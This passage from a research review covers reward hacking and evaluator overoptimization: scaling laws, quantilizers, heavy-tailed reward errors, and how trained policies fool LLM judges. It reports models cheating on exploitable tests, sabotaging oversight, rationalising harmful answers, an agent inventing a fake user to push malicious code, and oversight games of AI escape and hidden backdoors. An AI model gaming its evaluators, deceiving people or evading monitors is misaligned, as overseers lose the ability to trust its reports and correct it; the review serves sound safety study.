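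The evidence is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that sabotaged oversight more often after it learned to reward hack, while a comparison model did so less often. But a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although an internal feature linked to toxic personas became more active.

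In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied models that had first been trained to behave well. They taught gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's reasoning model, a "constitution" with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, then trained it further with rewards for breaking those rules. In one experiment, this further training used coding tasks with exploitable tests. On new coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

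The other experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with a constitution to 60%. After 120 steps there was little difference. However, the models with a constitution more often reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

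The models kept some of their good character. After the coding experiment, those with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike the ones they had practised on. After the other experiment, they lied barely more often than before on a separate honesty test. So the bad rewards taught more than a single trick, but they didn't make the models dishonest in general. These rewards also favoured rule-breaking throughout a stage of training, and an evaluator that makes only occasional mistakes might well do less damage.

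Christiano is much more alarmed. In *Sock puppets*, written for Forbes Australia, Field (2026) reports that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field writes that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and invented a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it.

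That agent deceived a person during a test rather than exploiting a reward model during training, so the example doesn't show that undeserved rewards taught it to deceive. It does show that a current model's misbehaviour can be skilful and aimed at people, unlike that of a policy that writes gibberish. Christiano's forecast also depends on more than faulty grading. As Patel summarizes it, Christiano's view is that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

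### Planning for helpers that fail

Gleave and colleagues doubted that researchers would make helpers robust in time, so they favoured *fault-tolerant alignment*, their term for designing training so that it still works when some helpers fail. They compared it to computer security, where programmers fix the holes they find but also limit what each program is allowed to do, so that any remaining hole does less damage.

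In practice, this means keeping the main model and its helpers apart. Unless a helper is needed to supply the reward, the main model shouldn't be able to query it and developers shouldn't use its results in training. Gleave and colleagues would also use several checks that work in different ways, such as searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and examining its internal workings. The model would then have to get past all of them at once to avoid detection. They warn against simply trusting a group of similar models, since one exploit can often work on several of them.

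Isolation is harder when the helper has to supply the reward. In that case, they suggest reducing the pressure to exploit it, for example by starting from a model that imitates people and limiting how far training can then move it. Developers could also change the procedure in the evaluator's favour, such as by periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint.

Some errors may be tolerable anyway. Gleave and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, takes away 10 for a crash and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The car can be tricked into wasting its passengers' time, but not into crashing. This evaluator is exploitable but not dangerous, so it might be enough to make evaluators reliable about the worst outcomes.

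A check is hard to isolate from training because it is useful only if developers act on it, and each time they retrain a model because it failed, they select slightly for models that pass. Keeping one more check in reserve helps. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the detector still scored many of the lies it missed as more suspicious than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

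Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* takes a similar approach to the policy itself. A spillway carries excess water away before it can damage a dam. Similarly, developers would give a model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking, so that faulty rewards strengthen that motive instead of a dangerous one, such as a desire to deceive them. It may be hard to control so precisely what a model learns from faulty rewards. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding their models for following the constitution during the coding experiment, the models did not cheat any less.

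## How optimization magnifies an evaluator's errors

Suppose a language model writes many answers to one question and a reward model scores them all. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, the top-scoring answer probably has a positive error, because overrated answers are more likely to come first. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

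A policy trained against an evaluator also searches for high scores, so it likewise favors outputs that the evaluator scores too high. The damage depends on how hard the policy searches and what kinds of errors the evaluator makes.

### Keeping the best of n answers

The simplest search is *best-of-n* selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's weights.

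As the number of draws n grows, the result depends on the evaluator's accuracy over a smaller set of answers. With 50 draws, the winner has a 92% chance of coming from the 5% of possible answers the evaluator rates highest. With 1,000 draws, it has a 63% chance of coming from the top 0.1%. An evaluator could therefore be right about 99.9% of a model's answers and still pick a bad one most of the time.

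Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose that quality and error are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have an average of zero. Among answers with a score of s, the average quality is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of every high score is error. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 1,000 answers would have an average score of about 4.6 but a true quality of only 2.3. Someone who could see the true quality would get 3.2.

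The winner's quality is disappointing in this case, but it still rises with n. Independent, bell-shaped errors make selection less effective, but they never make more selection harmful. Quality can fall only if the evaluator is wrong in a more systematic way about extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and selection will then favour answers that are far too long.

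They call the first effect *regressional Goodhart* and the second *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the original model. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, drawing each new batch of answers from the updated policy, so it can reach answers that the original model would practically never produce.

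### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before further optimization does harm. That would normally take an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the gold standard.

This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The team kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded. They scaled the gold scores so that those of the starting policy had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

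One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model preferred it to the sponge. The gold standard in this experiment makes mistakes too.)

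Single questions are noisy, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score is then close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

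For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, which gives a result in nats. To see what the curve implies, take the purely illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
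| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reaching zero would take about 200 billion answers, which nobody draws in practice, so best-of-n with these values would waste computation more than it would do harm.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the second formula gives a peak gold score of 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 55 nats.

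A KL divergence of 10 nats under one method isn't comparable to 10 nats under the other, because reinforcement learning needed much more divergence both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

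### Larger reward models and more training data

As the proxy reward models grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and later. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes, and the benefit of size came entirely from the lower β. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

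Two later papers describe Gao and colleagues' findings in opposite ways. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) says they found that overoptimization gets worse as reward models and their training sets grow. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) says that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. The original results support the second summary on size and contradict the first on both size and data.

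Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

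### What later experiments confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. The formula for the reinforcement-learning curve fitted GPT-4's judgements of these policies about twice as well as a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

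Khalaf and colleagues proved that as n increases in best-of-n, true quality can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one test, they made a proxy agree perfectly with the true score except in the top 5% of answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, a softer selection rule that sometimes passes over the proxy's top-scoring answer gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

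Like the original, most of these experiments are weakened by using another learned model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this weakness by using competition maths problems with known answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. The policy reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the increase in score to changes in style. The low accuracy alone isn't surprising, because the problems were very hard for such a small model, but the evaluator's scores didn't reflect it.

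Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different effect of policy size. They trained policies to write stories, using LLM judges for the reward and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the reward came from a judge that reasons before its verdict, the gold rating of the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked around step 130 of 460. A policy half that size peaked around step 320, and the two smallest kept improving until near the end. Larger policies did better when the judge gave only a verdict.

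This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence and not at equal numbers of steps. It does make it less safe to assume that more capable policies are no quicker to find an evaluator's errors. (Raychev and colleagues also varied the judge's size and found that larger judges generally trained better policies.)

The original study left open how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of its start and learns from M comparisons can then gain at most about

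σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization, so the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to data clearly diminish fast. They haven't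 yet tested the rule on policies that undergo training, where the distances can be much larger.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

If quality falls only after a certain amount of optimization, the obvious defence is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It proves, in a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A suitable proxy can still be useful to an agent with constrained capabilities.

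The usual constraint is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it worked like *early stopping*, or ending the training run sooner. However strong the penalty was, it didn't measurably improve the gold score for a given distance the policy had moved, though it did raise the proxy's score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds in general, a KL penalty helps developers stop near the peak gold score but doesn't raise that peak.

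Either way, developers have to know where the peak is, and they can't find it from the proxy's score, which keeps rising. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best value of n, but it needs a sample of answers with their true scores. This is reasonable when a trustworthy measure exists but is expensive, such as a panel of experts who can grade a few hundred answers. It doesn't help when nobody can grade the answers reliably. The rule of Aouad and colleagues doesn't need true scores, but it depends on p, which is hard to know for a real model.

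Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a human might do. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

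This gives a simple guarantee. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If q is 1%, an action that had a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen now has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if the evaluator gives it an absurdly high score. The expected harm can also grow by a factor of at most 100. (Best-of-n has the same kind of cap, since drawing n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely to appear.)

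The guarantee is only useful if serious errors are rare in the trusted distribution. If an evaluator overrates 2% of ordinary answers and puts them all at the top of the ranking, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose one of them every time. The protection also weakens over long tasks. An agent that separately quantilizes ten actions in a row, with q = 10% each time, could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

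### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits an average over the policy's answers, not how much more likely any individual answer can become. A policy can therefore make an extremely rare answer vastly more likely with little increase in KL divergence, provided that it still gives that answer only occasionally. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 nats.

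*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this matters depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how high the scores of rare answers can go. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose an answer from the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats. If it gives answers that score above a million instead, once in 100,000 answers is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by going further into the tail.

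This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the score by 10 takes about 10 more nats of KL divergence, whatever the starting threshold.

If the extreme scores come from errors, a policy can have a very high average score and a tiny KL divergence from the model it started from, but almost the same quality as that model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty eventually makes quality arbitrarily high.

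They then tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random strings and for a chatbot's answers mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 points for 13 nats of KL divergence, far less than ordinary selection could achieve with the same divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it can't rule out higher scores elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues have since trained a model to write gibberish that a leading reward model scores far above good answers, although they used no KL penalty.

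Even where heavy tails exist, the theorem shows only that such policies are possible, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually produce one. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. In their example, a reward model makes errors only on middling answers, and its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers, so extreme selection picks those over the best ones.

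One remedy is to replace the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of extreme scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this keeps the average score bounded at a fixed budget. The proof covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not ones as heavy as the 1/t³ tail in the example.

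Developers can also cap the score, as a judge that grades from 0 to 1 does automatically. A cap prevents a handful of answers from dominating the average, but a policy can still produce mostly bad answers that get full marks. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore treats a capped score as heavy-tailed when many answers score near the maximum, and uses the shape of the tail to analyse when selection should be bold or cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also makes best-of-n more pessimistic about high scores, using a single reward model without retraining it.

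### The price of staying close

Any limit on movement also limits honest improvement. Even with a perfect evaluator and unlimited data, the gain is at most σ√(2K) by the formula from Aouad and colleagues. This follows because the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and choosing the t that minimizes this bound gives the formula. A limit of K = 2 nats therefore allows at most 2 standard deviations of improvement, and raising that to 4 takes 8 nats.

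Raychev and colleagues saw a drawback of this kind in training when they tried five strengths for the term that ties the policy to its starting model. The peak gold rating was 357 points on a chess-style scale with the strongest tie and 1,122 with the weakest. The runs were fairly short, so the loosely tied policy may not have reached the point where quality falls. The gold judge may also have been too generous. In one of their other runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

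The restriction is most severe for skills the starting model hardly has. If that model solves a kind of problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it must be about 14 nats from the starting model. A KL budget of 5 nats would rule that policy out, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would raise the success rate to at most one in 10,000. Developers who want a model to learn something new have to let it move far from its starting point, where the evaluator has had the least chance to learn what good answers look like.

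## Whether a more capable judge is harder to game

Developers who can't keep a policy close to its starting point need an evaluator that is harder to exploit, and the obvious candidate is a more capable model. Gao and colleagues found that policies lost less quality to overoptimization when the reward model was larger. Stronger judges also helped in most experiments with LLM judges, but how much they helped varied widely, and researchers disagree about what that depends on.

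### The gap account and the judge account

On the *gap account*, a judge's vulnerability to gaming depends on how capable it is compared with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On the *judge account*, vulnerability depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever policy it grades.

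Suppose a company always uses its previous model to grade the next one, and each model improves on the last by the same amount. Grading gets safer with every generation if the risk of gaming depends on how capable the judge is, but not if it depends on the capability gap between the judge and the model it grades, because that gap stays the same.

Most experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the policy exploited it sooner, but a weaker judge is both less accurate and further behind the policy, so either account would explain the result. Distinguishing them requires a crossed design, in which several policies train against several judges and some policy-judge pairs have similar capability gaps but different judges.

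### An experiment with twelve pairs

Wang used a crossed design for his experiment on grade-school maths. He trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against seven frozen judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against five, without a KL penalty. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families of open models.

He measured each judge's accuracy by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. He took this measurement on each policy's answers before training, and it also enters his measure of the gap:

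capability gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The outcome was the fooled fraction, which runs from 0 (no change from before training) to 1 (every wrong answer accepted). To make the judges comparable, Wang set each one's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table gives the average number of training steps before the fooled fraction reached 0.3, and the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

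| Judge | Policy | AUC | Steps to 0.3 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
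| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. The rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

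Wang planned two comparisons in advance to test how quickly policies learned to fool their judges. In one, the smaller policy faced the 3B Qwen judge, a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy faced the 7B Qwen judge, a gap of 1.49. On the gap account, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool, because it was further ahead of its policy. Instead, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 in that pair 3.5 times sooner. This figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the fooled fraction for the 7B judge levelled off just below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, the pair with the 3B judge got there 2.6 times sooner. The other planned comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

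The policies did not get noticeably better at maths. No pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Under the 3B judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy's answers to fresh problems rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under the OLMo 1B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell to 2%, but under the 7B Qwen judge both policies ended with about the same accuracy as they started with.

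Accuracy rose on the answers sampled during training. In the pairs that Wang checked, most of this gain came from the policy giving its single most likely answer more consistently, rather than from learning better answers. After 50 steps under the 3B judge, the smaller policy's randomly sampled answers were 13 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 0.4 points.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had evidently kept it from improving. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise, so its lack of progress may have had little to do with the judges.

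The most accurate judge, the 7B Qwen model, also missed simple mistakes, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 in the example about children's drawings. The 3B judge accepted a solution to another problem containing "3 * 2000 - 500 = 550". Before training, the smaller policy had already written short, fluent, wrong solutions to that problem, and the judge had accepted one of them.

Wang sorted 220 of the accepted answers by their first error. In 127 the approach was wrong, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and in 28 the policy misread a quantity. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the smaller Qwen judges, so the better judge seems to have had milder forms of much the same weaknesses.

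### What twelve pairs cannot settle

The results favour the judge account but don't establish it. For a given policy, Wang's gap is a function of AUC minus a constant, so AUC and the gap rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can show which measure predicts better, and both policies are small and weak at maths. When Wang tested whether AUC predicted the outcomes better than the gap did, the intervals for the difference included zero for both depth and speed. Those intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 12 pairs as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

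The experiment also barely tests the case that worries people most, a policy more capable than its judge. Only the Qwen3 0.6B judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. The policy fooled it about as quickly and completely as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge. The smaller judge therefore showed no sign of being easier to fool, but both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for it to do worse.

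All the judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and a frontier model that reasons at length might behave differently, whether as the judge or as the policy. Only two policy sizes were tested, so there could still be a threshold above which a policy suddenly finds much better exploits.

A judge's accuracy also depends partly on the policy it grades. Four of Wang's judges graded both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. If better policies make mistakes that are harder to spot, the explanation based on the judge's accuracy partly reduces to the one based on the capability gap between judge and policy.

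### The same judge with stronger policies

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this without training. They had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. On maths, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B.

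Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Stronger ones more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the drop, since they would account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. These results are the best evidence for the gap account, though none of the models had learned to exploit a checker.

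A training experiment at Scale AI suggests the opposite. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions, with a judge awarding points from a rubric. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of a policy's newly earned rubric points were unanimously rejected by three frontier models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the undeserved share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% while a policy with 7 billion parameters was trained. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies gave better answers overall but didn't exploit the judge noticeably more.

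The tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. Checking a proof-like solution means finding any flaw in a chain of reasoning, and a strong policy can make that flaw hard to see. Most rubric points only require checking whether an answer mentions something, and a judge that makes mistakes on these checks may make them equally often for every policy.

### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

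Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the problem as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. They had language models play four such games against each other and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the ratings are G and H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

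Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. They assume that a rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play the game, rises in a straight line as its general ability improves, and flattens again once it can't play any better.

On the straight part, let the Guard have general ability g and the Houdini g + Δ. If the lines have intercepts a and slopes m, then

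H − G = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G) · g + m_H · Δ

Both accounts are special cases of this formula. If the two slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and the outcome depends only on the gap Δ. If the Houdini's slope is zero, the outcome depends only on the Guard's ability, as in the judge account.

The four games gave different slopes:

- **Debate.** Two models argue opposite sides and the Guard judges. The Guard's rating rose with general ability, and the debaters' ratings stayed flat.
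- **Wargames.** An AI tries to escape from a fictional company in a simulated story. Again the Guard improved and the Houdini hardly did.
- **Mafia.** Villagers try to identify a hidden killer. Both roles improved with ability, the villagers faster.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a malicious behaviour in a program. The Houdini's slope was steeper, so at a fixed gap the Guard's chances get worse as both models improve. Stronger Houdinis didn't hide their backdoors any better, though. They more often wrote ones that worked.

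So the answer may depend on the task, with debate and Wargames close to the judge account and the other two somewhere else.

Under the formula, a Guard can also lose badly when it is much weaker than its Houdini. For a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge that guesses gets 50%. These estimates already account for oversight in stages, where each approved model becomes the Guard for a stronger one. However, the models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and none had trained against its Guard. A policy trained against one judge for thousands of steps could do better than these ratings imply.

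### How much protection a better judge buys

In each of Wang's three model families, the smaller policy fooled the larger judge less, but the benefit of a larger judge varied widely. Increasing the judge from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered the final fooled fraction by 0.44 in the Qwen family, while increasing it from 1 to 7 billion lowered the fraction by only 0.14 in the OLMo family. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo, so size alone is a poor guide to how well a judge will resist being fooled.

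Replacing the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 7B one postponed the 0.3 mark only modestly, from step 14 to step 49. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a policy trained on its own model's judgements could raise its pass rate from 72% to 94% while only 20% of its answers were correct. Stronger judges did not close this gap.

A stronger judge helped much more in the Scale AI experiment. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new points in medicine that were undeserved stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement. The stronger judge seems to have prevented the decline, at least for the length of the run, though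 they ran each set-up only once.

A judge's accuracy on a test set does not reliably predict whether it will resist gaming. Judges' AUC worked fairly well as a predictor for Wang, and it correctly ordered three new judges by how deeply the policy would fool them, which a random ordering would do one time in six. But when Lyu and colleagues used judges' accuracy to predict which junk strings a policy would exploit, the predictions were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379. Their exposure measure predicted this with an AUC of 0.974.

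The kind of exploit probably explains the difference. Wang's policies fooled judges with ordinary wrong answers, and an accuracy test includes many of those but few junk strings.

Raychev and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in story writing. Training with one judge produced a better policy than training with a later version of it, though the earlier version agreed with the gold standard on 79.2% of test pairs and the later one on 82.3%. Judges that reason before giving a verdict were also more accurate on the test pairs but usually produced worse policies. But the 4-billion-parameter policy did best when trained with the largest verdict-only judge, which had 14 billion parameters.

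Even a judge that makes few mistakes can only apply the criteria it has. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. In both medicine and science, training with the strong judge still reduced overall quality by less than half as much as training with the weak one.

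## How policies learn to deceive judges that reason

Many LLM judges read an answer and give a verdict at once. A reasoning model can write out its reasoning before deciding on a score. This seems likely to reduce blind spots, because a quick verdict may rest on surface features such as length or a confident tone, while a judge that works through the answer has more chances to detect problems.

Some evidence supports this hope. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models while varying how long the models reasoned. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports gains for smaller open models too, but finds that more reasoning makes a model less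 robust if attackers can read the reasoning. This weakness may matter little for judges, because a policy in training normally receives only the score.

Developers already train models with such judges. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the team behind CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason, froze it and used its verdicts as reward. An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

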